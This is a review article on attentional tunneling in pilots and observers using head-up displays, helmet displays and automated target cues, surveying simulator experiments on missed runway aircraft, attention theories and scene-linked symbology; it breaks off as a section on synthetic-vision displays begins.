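# Attentional tunneling caused by automated target cueing and head-up overlays

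## What overlays and target cues do, and what attentional tunneling means

Attentional tunneling means keeping attention on one source or object for longer than is justified, given the expected consequences of neglecting everything else. It is a known side effect of two kinds of aid: transparent displays that lay symbols over a scene, and marks that point an observer to a target. In an experiment for the US Army, observers searched a projected landscape of hills while an arrow on a simulated helmet display led them to a camouflaged tank. A nuclear device stood near some of the tanks and was not marked, although the instructions ranked it above every other target. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, found that observers reported the device 53 percent of the time when it stood near a marked tank and 72 percent of the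 time when it stood near an unmarked soldier. Each trial ended with the first object reported, so observers may have missed some of the devices only because they found the tank first.

The arrow in that experiment is a cue, a mark that shows where software has detected a possible target. A cue can also be a reticle (an aiming mark) or a box. On video it is often a target box, a rectangle drawn around the possible target. The nuclear device was an uncued target, an object that the observer should report but the system has not marked. It was also a high-priority target, which observers are told to report before any other. The literature has several names for what happened in the experiment. Yeh and colleagues call it "cognitive tunneling", and Prinzel and Risser (2004), in *Head-Up Displays and Attention Capture*, use "attention capture" and "cognitive capture" for much the same problem in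 pilots.

### What the displays show and why people adopted them

A head-up display (HUD) is a fixed transparent display that places symbols in the user's forward view. A pilot on approach looks through it at the runway and sees airspeed, altitude and heading in the same line of sight. A helmet-mounted display (HMD) moves with the wearer's head, so its symbols lie over whatever the wearer faces. The lines, numbers and marks that either display adds to the view are called its symbology.

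In a typical see-through HMD, a small image source on the helmet produces the symbols. Mirrors and a lens make the light rays parallel, so the eye can focus on the symbols as if they were far away. A final mirror, the combiner, superimposes the symbols on the view of the outside world. Some HMDs are opaque and replace that view, but the argument for overlays depends on the see-through kind.

Designers adopted HUDs mainly to reduce scanning. A pilot using a conventional instrument panel has to look down to read a dial and then look up again, and can't see the runway in the meantime. Prinzel and Risser describe the HUD's primary role as giving flight, navigation and guidance information in the forward view, so that the pilot can in theory follow the instruments and the outside scene together. The benefit depends on how far apart the instruments and the scene would otherwise be. In an experiment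 by Andre and Cashion that Yeh and colleagues review, people did worse at a tracking task when a second display was far enough away to need large head movements, but separations of less than 8 degrees made no difference.

The second reason is focus. An eye that moves from a panel at arm's length to a distant runway has to change the shape of its lens. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The National Research Council's *Helmet-Mounted Display Technology and Human Factors* (1995) puts it at up to 2 seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second for a glance, and Yeh and colleagues cite an older figure of up to 4 seconds. They also cite an experiment by Weintraub, Haines and Randle in which people read instruments and then decided whether a simulated runway was open. Refocusing slowed that decision by at most 70 milliseconds per diopter, the unit of focusing power. A panel 80 centimeters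 away is 1.25 diopters from a distant scene, so refocusing would add less than a tenth of a second. The 2- and 4-second figures are upper limits, and the time ordinarily saved by not refocusing is probably modest.

A HUD sits on a windshield or cockpit frame, so a pilot who turns to look for another aircraft loses sight of the symbols. An HMD moves with the pilot's head, so the symbols stay in view, and it can also mark things to the side. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which pilots with a head-tracked HMD detected targets better than pilots with a HUD, because they could turn their heads to search the terrain and then follow the targets they found.

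Cues serve a different purpose, faster search, and here a simple model shows how much an observer stands to gain. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, sets out the standard account of a person who inspects objects one at a time and stops at the target. If the scene holds N objects, each inspection takes a time t, and making the response takes a time a, then the average search time is

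unaided search: a + tN/2

search with a perfect cue: a + t

We divide by two because an observer reaches the target, on average, halfway through the objects. With 40 objects at a quarter of a second each, an unaided observer takes about 5 seconds to inspect them and a cued observer takes a quarter of a second. The time actually saved depends on the scene, since a bright or oddly colored target can catch the eye at once without a cue. In an earlier experiment that Warden reports, perfect cues in an augmented-reality headset (an HMD that can attach virtual marks to real objects) shortened searches by 3.28 seconds on average and reduced errors.

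The same arithmetic shows a drawback of cueing that the formula for search time leaves out. Someone who inspects half the objects before finding the target has about an even chance of having inspected any other given object, so unaided search also turns up objects that a cue would not have marked. An observer who goes straight to the marked object and stops there inspects nothing else. The model is too crude to predict how many uncued targets people will miss, partly because it ignores what they notice in peripheral vision, but it shows why even a perfectly accurate cue can lead them to miss other targets.

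### World-referenced and screen-referenced symbols

A world-referenced symbol, which aviation researchers also call conformal, stays on the object it refers to or points directly at it. For example, when the observer's head turns left, the reticle over a tank moves right across the display and so stays on the tank. A screen-referenced symbol stays in one place on the display, wherever the object is. For example, the numbers in a heading readout at the top of a HUD change as the aircraft turns, but the readout doesn't move on the display.

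The same information can often take either form. In the screen-referenced version of the Army experiment, the arrow stayed in the lower part of the display, and a reticle replaced it there once the tank came into view. Observers then knew the tank was somewhere in front of them but still had to find it. In the world-referenced version, the arrow moved along the edge of a circle as the observer's head turned, and the reticle then settled on the tank.

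World-referencing demands more of the equipment, which has to measure where the head points and redraw the symbols quickly enough that they don't trail behind their objects. In 1995, the National Research Council doubted that designers could achieve this for infantry soldiers except in special and fairly simple cases, such as the output of a weapon sight. Headsets have since made world-referenced symbols common, but tracking errors still put them in the wrong place.

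Both kinds of symbol take up room in the view. This causes overlay clutter, in which symbols hide or crowd the scene behind them. A line can hide a distant aircraft, and a dense group of numbers can make the aircraft harder to pick out. World-referenced symbols often add less clutter; a drawn horizon, for example, lies along the real one. But a reticle on a tank can cover the markings that the observer needs to identify it.

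### The definition of attentional tunneling

Researchers usually cite the definition of attentional tunneling that Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander published in 2009. By this definition, a person tunnels when they attend to one channel of information for longer than is optimal, given the expected cost of neglecting events on other channels. Wickens and Alexander also apply the term to someone who clings to one diagnosis of a fault, or to one task goal, while others need attention. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting attentional tunneling in aircraft pilots from recorded data, repeats their wording.

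A channel here is any source that a person can attend to, such as a dial, a group of symbols, a marked tank or the runway. It need not be a display. An earlier paper, Wickens's *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), reviews evidence that placing information on a HUD and using compelling three-dimensional displays can produce tunneling. It adds fault management and automation-induced complacency as other possible causes. For example, a crew absorbed in a warning light can tunnel without any overlay.

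The definition also requires a duration. Observers are supposed to look at cues, so tunneling begins only when they keep looking past the point at which looking elsewhere would have been more valuable. That point depends on the third element, the expected cost of neglect, which is the chance that something important happens elsewhere multiplied by the loss if the observer misses it. Suppose one search in ten contains a second, unmarked target, and an observer who keeps studying the marked one will miss it. Continuing is then a mistake if the loss from a miss is more than ten times the gain from the extra look.

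Focusing on a cue is therefore an error only when the neglected object matters enough. An observer who fixes on the marked tank and overlooks a parked truck has used the cue well if nothing else of value can turn up in the scene. But if a nuclear device might be beside the tank, the same habit is tunneling, even in searches where no device is present, because the definition depends on the expected cost of neglect and not on the outcome of a single search.

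Experiments seldom quantify the harm of a miss. Yeh and colleagues told their observers that the nuclear device took precedence, which ranks the targets but doesn't specify how much worse one miss is than another. Their results can show that a cue changes what people detect, but the judgment that people stayed with the cue too long depends on the ranking in the instructions. The same report documents the misses but describes cases of tunneling as rare. It concludes that the benefits of head-up information greatly outweigh the harm of missing surprising, infrequent events, though it adds that researchers had done little work on the question. Anyone who considers a rare miss more harmful can accept the same data and reject that conclusion.

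### How tunneling differs from similar failures

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible object because attention is on something else, even when the eyes fall on the object. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock chose the term in 1992. It is one possible outcome of tunneling, which describes how a person distributes attention over time. Tunneling can also keep a person from ever looking toward the object. Inattentional blindness can occur without tunneling, as when a person misses something unimportant while properly attending to something that matters more.

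Many studies lack the measurements needed to tell these apart. In the Army experiment, the observers' field of view sometimes passed over a target they did not report. But the equipment tracked the observers' heads, not their eyes, so a target could cross the middle of the glasses while the observer was looking to one side.

Reports from the field are even harder to interpret. Squad and team leaders who used experimental Army infantry equipment told a National Research Council panel that they had failed to see an ambush target that appeared several times. They had been diligently watching the ground where they expected it, and the Council suggests narrowed attention as one possible explanation. But the squad had also moved farther from that ground because they trusted that they could observe it with the equipment, so distance may have contributed.

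Automation bias is accepting what an automated aid says without checking the underlying evidence. The typical error is to report a false target because the system marked it, whereas tunneling makes people more likely to miss other objects. How often a system leads to automation bias depends partly on cue reliability, the share of its cues that mark a true target. Tunneling can occur even when cues are perfectly reliable, because reliability doesn't measure how many targets go unmarked. In the Army experiment, every cue marked a real target, but the system never marked the nuclear device. Across three experiments, Warden found that searchers tended to follow incorrect cues blindly, while tunneling away from an uncued high-priority target appeared only as a trend.

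Stress from danger or another source of high arousal can also make people notice less outside their main task, with or without an overlay or cue. The laboratory and simulator experiments on overlays and cues posed no threat to the observer, so fear cannot explain their results, but heavy workload could still explain some of them. Larish and Wickens suggested in 1991 that apparent tunneling on a HUD might be a general narrowing of attention during a demanding task rather than an effect of the symbols themselves.

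### Two routes to a missed object

Overlays and cues can cause people to miss an object in two ways. The first is that the symbols themselves hold attention. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested the hypothesis that people can attend to a HUD or to the world beyond it but not to both at once. If this is right, a pilot whose airspeed is displayed over the runway has both in view but can't attend to both, and may miss an aircraft directly behind the symbols while reading them.

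On the second route, the observer does attend to the outside scene, but the cue directs the search to one part of it and the neglected object lies elsewhere, as the nuclear device did. The doctoral thesis *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024) found that task-relevant cues drew attention to themselves and impaired the search for uncued targets. Irrelevant cues added clutter and may have increased inattentional blindness in some searches, although in a virtual-reality version of the experiment the results with these cues were closer to those with no cue.

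One mark can act by both routes. A bright reticle on a tank is a symbol that may hold the observer's attention and a cue that directs the search to the tank. It also adds clutter if it covers part of the scene. These effects need different remedies. Dimming the reticle may reveal an object behind it, but the reticle will still direct the observer to the tank first.

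## Pilots who missed an aircraft on the runway while using a head-up display

At an airline pilots' safety forum in 1968, Wallace warned that a pilot using a HUD might fixate on the symbols or on the outside scene and take in nothing from the other. Wallace was relying on impressions, and Naish, who worked on the early development of HUDs, had already run experiments that suggested otherwise. In the late 1970s, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluated HUDs in a joint project that included a study testing the question directly.

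### Still pictures of runways

In *The Role of Cognitive Switching in Head-Up Displays*, Fischer (1979) tested 12 airline pilots with a tachistoscope, which shows a picture for a precisely timed fraction of a second. One set of slides contained 24 color photographs of runways at four airports, taken from an approaching aircraft. Another set contained matching HUD symbols in green. The pilots saw a photograph alone, the symbols alone, or the symbols laid over the photograph, and then answered two questions. For the scene, they had to identify the airport and say whether there was another aircraft in the sky. For the symbols, they had to give the altitude and say whether the aircraft was on the correct descent path. They always knew beforehand which questions were coming.

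Fischer limited exposures to 25 milliseconds for the scene questions and 200 milliseconds for the symbol questions so that the pilots would make some errors. Without the overlay, pilots answered 89 percent of the scene questions correctly. This fell to 85.5 percent when the symbols first appeared over the photographs, but returned to 89 percent after six blocks of 24 slides. The symbols were harder to read against a photograph, with accuracy dropping from 80 to 69 percent at first and recovering only to 75 percent. Almost all of the lasting loss was on the altitude number, and Fischer noted that green symbols tended to wash out over green countryside.

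In a second experiment, the pilots had 112 milliseconds to answer one question about the symbols and one about the scene. Accuracy should have fallen if switching between the two took time, but pilots answered 81 percent of the symbol questions and 89 percent of the scene questions correctly. The apparent improvement on the symbols may come from the procedure, because Fischer always asked the symbol question first in this experiment and her data showed that second answers were often less accurate. Still, there was no sign that the pilots' attention stayed fixed on the symbols.

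The test was easy, mainly because the pilots were looking for aircraft, but also because they had nothing to fly. Only 6 of the 24 photographs contained another aircraft, so a pilot who always answered "no" would have scored 75 percent on that question. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of detection than they seem. One of Fischer's observations hints at the opposite conclusion. When the questions concerned only the scene, most pilots said afterwards that they had sometimes been unaware of the symbols in front of them. Fischer took this as evidence that pilots can ignore a HUD when they don't need it, but it also shows that a person can have an overlay and a scene in the same line of sight and notice only one of them.

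### The aircraft on the runway

Fischer cautioned that her results might not apply to real flight and recommended repeating the study in a simulator. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) put eight commercial airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. The pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in low visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. The guidance was misaligned with the runway in some approaches, and in others a large jet was on the runway, apparently taxiing into position for takeoff.

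The pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the jet when using the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots using the HUD never saw the jet. The HUD average presumably excludes these two, since they had no response time, and so understates the difference.

The gap between the averages is 2.38 seconds. In that time, an airliner approaching at a typical 140 knots covers about 171 meters and, on a standard 3-degree descent, loses about 9 meters (30 feet) of height. Pilots on this kind of approach often have to decide at 200 feet whether they can land, about 16 seconds before the aircraft would reach the ground. A delay of 2.38 seconds uses up part of that margin but would usually leave time to climb away, so the two misses are the more serious result.

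It is hard to tell whether the HUD's position caused any of this, because the HUD also showed a computer-drawn flight path, whereas the instrument panel had conventional dials. According to Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, Fischer, Haines and Price explained the delay by where pilots got their most accurate guidance late in the approach. Pilots with the HUD got it from the display, and pilots with the dials got it from the runway outside. Pilots with the dials therefore had a good reason to look at the runway earlier, and would have found the jet sooner even if the HUD did not hold anyone's attention. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, which seems to describe the same sessions, reports that all but one of the pilots kept flying with the HUD after they came out of the cloud, which fits this explanation.

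There were also very few usable results. An experimenter pointed out the jet to two of the pilots, which by Long's count left four valid trials with the HUD and two without it. Even if all four HUD responses were slower than both of the others, the clearest ordering possible, that would be one of 15 possible orderings and would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually require a probability below 5 percent.

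In another part of the experiment, pilots seemed able to look past the symbols. When the HUD guided them to one side of the runway, seven of the eight said that they abandoned it as soon as the runway appeared and steered by what they could see. Boucek, Pfaff and Smith ran almost the same test in 1983, and Boucek concluded that pilots responded quickly to the real world once it became visible. But the pilots were waiting to see the runway as they came out of cloud, and had no similar reason to search it for another aircraft.

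### The same symbols in both positions

In 1991, Larish and Wickens tested whether the position of the symbols matters by showing the same ones head-up and head-down. They used two monitors, one above the other, and lenses that made both appear equally far away, so that neither the format nor refocusing could explain a difference. Long reports that pilots flying head-up responded faster to an expected type of warning light, but more slowly to an unexpected warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and to an aircraft on the runway. However, the outside view was crude, which may have made the symbols harder to separate from the scene than they would be in flight.

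Wickens, Martin-Emerson and Larish repeated the experiment in 1993 with a wide, detailed view. Pilots took an average of 22.5 seconds to respond to the aircraft on the runway when head-up and 16.3 seconds when head-down. The gap was larger than in the 727 simulator but not statistically reliable. Such long response times suggest that many pilots were unsure what they were looking at, and differences in how quickly they decided could have hidden any effect of the display or produced an apparent one.

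Long's own experiment is the best controlled of the group. Wickens supervised it, and it appears to be the one that later papers cite as Wickens and Long (1995). Thirty-two licensed pilots, with 70 to 4,250 hours of flying experience, sat 3 meters from a large screen. The upper part showed the outside view, and a black area below it represented the instrument panel. Long showed the same symbols either over the runway (head-up) or 13 degrees lower, in the black area (head-down). Each pilot flew 36 approaches through cloud, including 10 for practice, half of them head-up and half head-down.

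Half of the pilots had conformal symbols, including a runway outline that lay over the real runway. The other half had two conventional needles that showed how far the aircraft was from the correct path. The cloud base varied, and on some approaches the pilots reached the decision height of 200 feet without seeing the ground and had to climb away. Because they didn't know when the runway would appear, they had to divide their attention.

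On the last approach the pilots came out of the cloud at 220 feet, and a wide-body airliner taxied onto the runway in front of them. Long measured the time until they applied full power and raised the nose to go around (abandon the landing and climb). He excluded seven pilots from the analysis. One had taken part in the 1991 experiment and was not surprised. The other six said they had seen the airliner but waited to find out whether it would take off in time, which was reasonable because at 90 knots they had nearly half a minute before reaching the ground.

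Among the remaining 25, the pilots flying head-up took longer to go around. If position had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than 4 percent of the time. So the delay in the 727 simulator was probably not due to the symbology alone. But Long's measure doesn't show when the pilots first saw the airliner, because it also includes the time they spent deciding what to do.

Long also suggested that conformal symbols might reduce the delay. When the two groups were analyzed separately, pilots with needles showed a nearly reliable delay and those with the runway outline showed none. But the groups had only 14 and 11 pilots, and a direct test found no reliable difference between them. In describing the results, Long calls the two delays approximately equal, which is the safer reading.

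### What the pilots gained

The HUD also had advantages in these experiments, although the evidence for some of them is weaker than summaries usually suggest. In the 727 simulator, pilots stayed closer to the correct path with the HUD in every condition, vertically and horizontally. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one involving the jet on the runway, because a better-drawn display might have helped just as much on the instrument panel.

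Long's results counter that objection. In cloud, pilots followed the path more accurately head-up than head-down, whichever symbols they had (p < 0.0001). Long attributed this to reduced scanning. After the runway came into view, only pilots with the runway outline, not those with needles, kept the advantage. Pilots also held their airspeed slightly less well head-up during this phase. Long suggested that the scene behind the small airspeed number made it harder to use.

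Researchers, including Long in his abstract, often credit HUDs with helping pilots switch faster from the instruments to the outside view. Long's pilots tended to call "runway in sight" sooner when flying head-up, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). The display's position made no detectable difference to how quickly they corrected their course when the guidance was misaligned with the runway. Both measurements were noisy. The first included the time the pilot took to speak and the experimenter took to press a key. A modest benefit is plausible, but the evidence that HUDs help pilots follow the flight path is much stronger.

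All 16 pilots who used the conformal symbols preferred them head-up, and 11 of the 16 who used needles preferred those head-up too. Preference is a poor guide to the risk, because each pilot had dozens of approaches on which to notice that flying was easier but only one on which to notice the drawback.

### Expected and unexpected events

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared equivalent information head-up and head-down. Performance was better with HUDs for most tasks. The exceptions were following a path in cruise flight and detecting entirely unexpected events on final approach. Conformal symbols generally worked better than non-conformal ones.

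This limits the problem to far fewer situations than the phrase "HUDs cause tunneling" implies. Pilots tend to see things they are expecting sooner with a HUD, and *Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays*, a report on general aviation for the FAA, counts the runway among those things. However, the meta-analysis is not fully independent evidence. Few experiments had put something unexpected on the runway, and Wickens had worked on several of them, so the pooled effect probably depends heavily on the same small groups of pilots.

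Zuschlag and Hayashi (2003) also found mixed evidence in *Issues and Knowledge Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays in Air Transports*, a literature review for the FAA, which needed criteria for approving HUDs in airliners. Pilots using HUDs generally detected outside events at least as fast as pilots using instruments lower down, though extra symbols slowed detection. Zuschlag and Hayashi judged that researchers still disagreed too much about how to explain "attention trapping" to give designers any guidelines on it. They recommended showing only the symbols needed for the current task and keeping the center of the display as clear as possible.

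One test in a real aircraft gave the opposite result from the simulator tests. Richard Newman of Crew Systems told Long in 1994 that the FAA had hired his company to look for tunneling as part of approving a new HUD. Crews of two flew approaches in a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, with a HUD on the left side only. Some approaches had an obstruction on the runway, and the pilots with the HUD noticed it sooner than the pilots on the right. Newman said the difference was statistically significant, but the details were proprietary, so other researchers could not check them. The two pilots may also have had different duties, and the pilot landing the aircraft has more reason to watch the runway.

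Long took the result seriously, although he thought pilots might separate the symbols from the scene more easily in a real aircraft. In a simulator, a computer draws both, so they look alike. In an aircraft, the glowing symbols stand out against solid, textured ground. If he was right, the simulators exaggerate the effect.

### Small samples and a single surprise

An experimenter can surprise a pilot with an aircraft on the runway only once, because after that the pilot looks for another. Long therefore kept the airliner for the last approach. He could compare how well each pilot followed the path head-up and head-down over many approaches, which cancels out differences in skill. But each pilot gave only one response to the surprise, so he had to compare one group of pilots with another. A few slow or hesitant pilots in one group can noticeably shift its average.

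Average delays are easier to estimate than miss rates. None of the 16 pilots flying head-up on Long's last approach seems to have missed the airliner. But even if a HUD caused one pilot in eight to miss it, a group of 16 would have no misses about 12 percent of the time. The two misses in the 727 simulator show that airline pilots can overlook a large aircraft straight ahead while using a HUD, but not how often that would happen or how much more often than with a panel. Comparing miss rates would take far more pilots than any of these experiments tested.

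The simulator studies also cannot establish how often airline pilots would miss an aircraft on the runway. Long's pilots met the airliner on their 36th approach, whereas a working pilot may make thousands of landings without finding another aircraft on the runway. Pilots in service would expect one even less, which could make the delay longer. But Long's pilots also flew alone, and a second pilot might see an aircraft that the first had missed. Fischer wrote that in American airliners of the time, one pilot usually watched the instruments while the other watched outside.

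## Why attention stays with the symbols

A HUD puts the instruments and the outside scene in one line of sight, but a pilot may still attend to only one of them, because attention selects only part of what reaches the eyes. Some psychologists think attention selects a region of space and others think it selects an object, and the two kinds of theory make opposite predictions about a HUD.

### Attention to a place or to an object

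Space-based theories compare attention to a spotlight. A person takes in whatever lies inside the beam and has to move the beam to take in anything else. Long reviews the measurements behind this idea, including Eriksen and Yeh's 1985 estimate that moving a narrow beam takes about 70 milliseconds. Long also cites findings that an irrelevant item slows the response to a target if it lies within about one degree of it, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. If attention works this way, a pilot should be able to take in the runway and an airspeed number displayed over it at the same time, with some interference between them.

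Object-based theories hold that the visual system first sorts a scene into separate objects, or groups, mainly by common motion, common color and continuous outlines, and that attention then selects one group at a time. A person takes in all the parts of that group together but has to leave it to take in another, even if the two overlap. In 1975, Neisser and Becklen superimposed images of two games on one screen. Viewers who followed one game were very poor at noticing events in the other, even conspicuous ones, although a spotlight of attention on the screen should have covered both. Becklen and Cervone found in 1983 that viewers improved with practice, so the limit is not absolute.

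The theories differ most clearly on the effect of distance. Suppose a designer moves an altitude number closer to the ground path a pilot must follow. If attention works like a spotlight, the pilot should find it easier to use both. If attention selects objects, the move shouldn't help, because the number is still part of the display and not part of the world outside. Both principles may operate at once. Kramer and Jacobsen found in 1991 that an irrelevant item a quarter of a degree from the target didn't interfere if it belonged to a different object, but Long interprets their results as showing that distance mattered more overall.

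### The time it takes to switch

At NASA's Ames Research Center, David Foyle, Robert McCann and their coworkers tested whether people treat a HUD as a separate object. McCann and colleagues showed 20 students a simple night-time runway drawn in yellow lines, beneath a light blue HUD with four small boxes. The runway grew and shifted as if the viewer were about to land, while the HUD stayed still. Then either "IFR" (instrument flight rules) or "VFR" (visual flight rules) appeared on the HUD or the runway. Wherever it appeared, "IFR" meant the student had to search the HUD, and "VFR" meant the runway. A quarter of a second later, three shapes appeared in each place. The student pressed one key to land if the relevant set contained a diamond, and another to go around if it contained a stop sign.

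Students knew where the letters would appear, so they began each trial with their attention on one source. When the relevant shapes were on the runway, students responded 148 milliseconds later if they had read the letters on the HUD than if they had read them on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD delayed responses by 63 milliseconds. The experimenters had kept the physical distances about equal, so a longer move of the attentional spotlight can't easily explain the delays.

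The irrelevant shapes provided another test. People usually respond faster when an irrelevant shape calls for the same key as the relevant one, but only if they have attended to it. On trials with a switch, the irrelevant shapes were on the source where the student had just read the letters, and students responded 33 milliseconds faster when the shapes matched. On trials without a switch, a matching shape on the other source made almost no difference. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant for errors but narrowly missed significance for response times. Students who stayed with one source seem to have ignored the other.

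These costs are much too small to explain the runway results by themselves. *Superimposed Symbology* (McCann and Foyle, 1994) reports that pilots in Long and Wickens's experiment responded to the airliner an average of 2.5 seconds later with head-up symbols, a delay about 17 times the longest switching cost. McCann and colleagues expected switches to take longer in flight, since their students had nothing to fly and knew that half of the trials would require a switch. Even so, most of the 2.5 seconds probably came from pilots starting to switch late or taking longer to decide what to do, rather than from the switch itself.

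Several differences between a HUD and the outside scene could make people see the HUD as a separate object. Its symbols stay still while the scene flows past, they are usually a bright green that is rare outside, and they stand upright while the markings on a runway recede into the distance. McCann and Foyle describe a further experiment in which the Ames group removed two of these differences. Giving the HUD and the runway the same color left the switching cost unchanged, but freezing the runway's motion halved it. The difference in perspective remained and may account for some of the other half.

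This result bears on Long's suggestion that pilots tunnel less in a real aircraft, where the symbols are easier to tell from the scene. The object-based theory suggests they would tunnel more, because anything that sets the symbols apart makes them a more distinct object. The Ames experiments support the theory on motion, but they did not compare a computer-drawn scene with a real one.

### The altitude number and the path

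In a simulation Brickner reported in 1989, people flew a helicopter through a slalom course of pylons while trying to stay at 100 feet. They could judge their height from the scene, and on some flights a superimposed number also showed their altitude. With the number, they held altitude more accurately but hit more pylons and missed more of the gaps between them.

Foyle, Sanford and McCann (1991), in *Attentional Issues in Superimposed Flight Symbology*, repeated the comparison with eight young men. Each flew at 100 feet along a winding line of small pyramids while simulated gusts pushed him off course. The experimenters told them to treat altitude and path as equally important, and scored both by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared deviation, which counts large deviations more heavily. The displayed number again improved altitude control and worsened path control.

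Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (*Head-Up Displays*, 1993) then tested the prediction about distance. Fourteen men flew a similar course with the altitude number close to the path, near the middle of the screen or in the upper left corner. Each position was about 8 degrees from the next. The number improved altitude control equally in all three positions, but path control suffered only when the number was close to the path. If attention worked like a spotlight, the reverse should have happened. The strict object-based theory doesn't fit either, because it gives no reason for distance to matter.

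A flaw in a closely related 1993 experiment might have produced this pattern. The distant numbers appeared against a plain sky, while the near one lay over moving ground, which could have made it harder to read. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, made the sky and ground equally bright and added a distant position low on the screen, against the ground. They tested 32 men with the number directly over the path, 7.7 degrees above it, 15.4 degrees away in the upper or lower left corner, or absent.

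The men followed the path significantly less accurately with the number directly over it than with the number in any other position. The evidence that they did worse with the number over the path than with no number is weaker, because the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-tailed test gave p = 0.08. Moving the number 7.7 degrees above the path raised their altitude error only slightly, from 21.0 to 21.9 feet. They followed the path better with the number in the upper corner than with no number.

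People use two sources better when they have to move their eyes between them, which seems odd. Stokes and Wickens had offered a possible reason in 1988, which Long quotes. Pilots who look down at a panel know that they can't see outside, so they keep to a routine of looking up. With a HUD they have no such reminder, and the routine may lapse. Foyle and colleagues similarly suggested that people may not be aware of which superimposed source they are attending to, and that an eye movement makes them aware. Long's head-down symbols were far enough from the runway to require an eye movement, so his results fit this explanation. But the Ames group measured errors in altitude and path, not where people looked, and the explanation remains a conjecture.

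The task may also determine where attention stays. Jarmasz (2003) argues in *Objects, Pilots, and the Act of Attending* that people use objects as tools for directing attention to whatever their knowledge and goals make relevant. On this view, task demands and training determine how far a pilot tunnels on a HUD or on part of one. Groen (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this view in *Attentional tunneling in pilots during a visual tracking task*. Eighteen military pilots controlled the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and roll) in cloud, and in some conditions also aimed a helmet display by turning their heads. They made more errors in controlling attitude while aiming, even when aiming took little effort, but extra clutter on the display had no effect.

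### Symbols that move with the scene

If a HUD stands apart from the scene because its symbols move differently, designers might solve the problem by making the symbols move as part of the scene. The Ames researchers called these scene-linked symbols. They are world-referenced, but they can also show information that has no location in the world, such as the aircraft's altitude. *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance* (Shelden, Foyle and McCann, 1997) distinguishes enhancements, which outline real objects such as a runway; augmentations, which add imaginary objects such as traffic lights on a taxiway; and virtual instruments, which show readings on a billboard that appears to stand beside the runway.

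McCann and Foyle tested the idea by placing virtual buildings, each exactly 100 feet tall, along the path. An object as tall as the viewer's eye height always reaches the horizon, however far away it is, so the 14 participants could hold an altitude of 100 feet by keeping the roofs level with the horizon. The buildings improved altitude control as much as the superimposed number did, without worsening path control.

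This result also helps rule out a simpler explanation of the earlier experiments, that people who see an exact altitude put more effort into holding it and less into following the path. If that were the reason, the buildings should have worsened path control too. When the display included both the buildings and the number, path control worsened again. People apparently kept reading the number even though the buildings gave them a cue that interfered less with following the path.

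Shelden and colleagues compared symbols that carried the same information. Fourteen men read their altitude from digits or a dial, which appeared either at a fixed place on the screen or at regular intervals along the ground path (scene-linked). All four formats improved altitude control equally. Compared with no altitude display, the fixed symbols made path control slightly worse (p = 0.055), and the scene-linked symbols made it better (p < 0.035).

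The improvement was unexpected, so the researchers ran a second experiment to find its cause. Thirty men, in three groups of ten, flew with and without scene-linked dials. One group's dials showed altitude. Another's showed compass heading, which was of little use on such a twisting path. The third group's dials had pointers that never moved. Only the altitude dials improved path control, so neither the extra markers nor their moving pointers can explain the benefit. Shelden and colleagues concluded that the benefit arises only when people use the symbols for their task, and that they then process the symbols and the path as one object.

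A simpler possible explanation is that the benefit came from where the dials directed the eyes, without any grouping. The scene-linked dials lay directly on the path, so men who needed their altitude had to look along the path to read it. Men with useless dials had no reason to look at them. The design worked under either explanation, but a scene-linked dial placed away from the path might not work.

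McCann and Foyle expected scene-linked symbols to help pilots notice other aircraft on the runway. Their flight tests did not include unexpected aircraft, however, and the theory gives reason to doubt the prediction. Long points out that people should group a runway outline with the real runway when the two move together, but not with nearby roads and parking lots. Scene-linking may therefore help people attend to the object a symbol marks but not to other objects. In Long's experiment, the runway outline did not reliably shorten the delay in responding to the airliner.

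### Roscoe's account of the eye's focus

Stanley Roscoe proposed that the problem lies in the eye rather than in attention. Although the symbols appear far away, the pilot can see signs that the display is near, such as its frame and the dirt and scratches on its glass. Roscoe argued that these signs cause the eye to drift toward its resting focus, which is much closer than the scene, so the scene blurs. In 1984 he reported that people have difficulty focusing on a HUD and the terrain at the same time. But Sanford and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which Sheehy and Gish found no shift in focus when people used HUD symbols.

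The simulations are stronger evidence against Roscoe's account as a general explanation. Brickner and the Ames group showed the symbols and the scene on the same monitor, and Long projected both onto one screen. The eye could focus on both at once, yet people still controlled the path less well or responded later to the airliner. The effect therefore does not require wrong focus, although wrong focus could add to it in a real aircraft.

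A rough calculation suggests that Roscoe's account is more plausible for small, distant traffic than for a large jet on the runway. The width of the blur in radians is the pupil's width in meters multiplied by the focusing error in diopters. An eye focused 1 meter away is out by 1 diopter for a distant scene, so with a 4-millimeter pupil each point spreads over about 0.23 degrees. An airliner 60 meters long spans about 2.6 degrees at 1.3 kilometers, roughly the distance at which Long's pilots came out of the cloud, so blur would soften its outline but not hide it. A light aircraft with a 10-meter wingspan spans only 0.11 degrees at 5 kilometers, and the same blur could make it very hard to see.

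### Compelling displays on the instrument panel

Researchers can use synthetic-vision displays to test whether symbols have to lie over the real scene to cause tunneling. These displays sit on the instrument panel and show a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead. Many mark the flight route with a row of boxes, called a tunnel, which researchers worried would hold pilots' attention.

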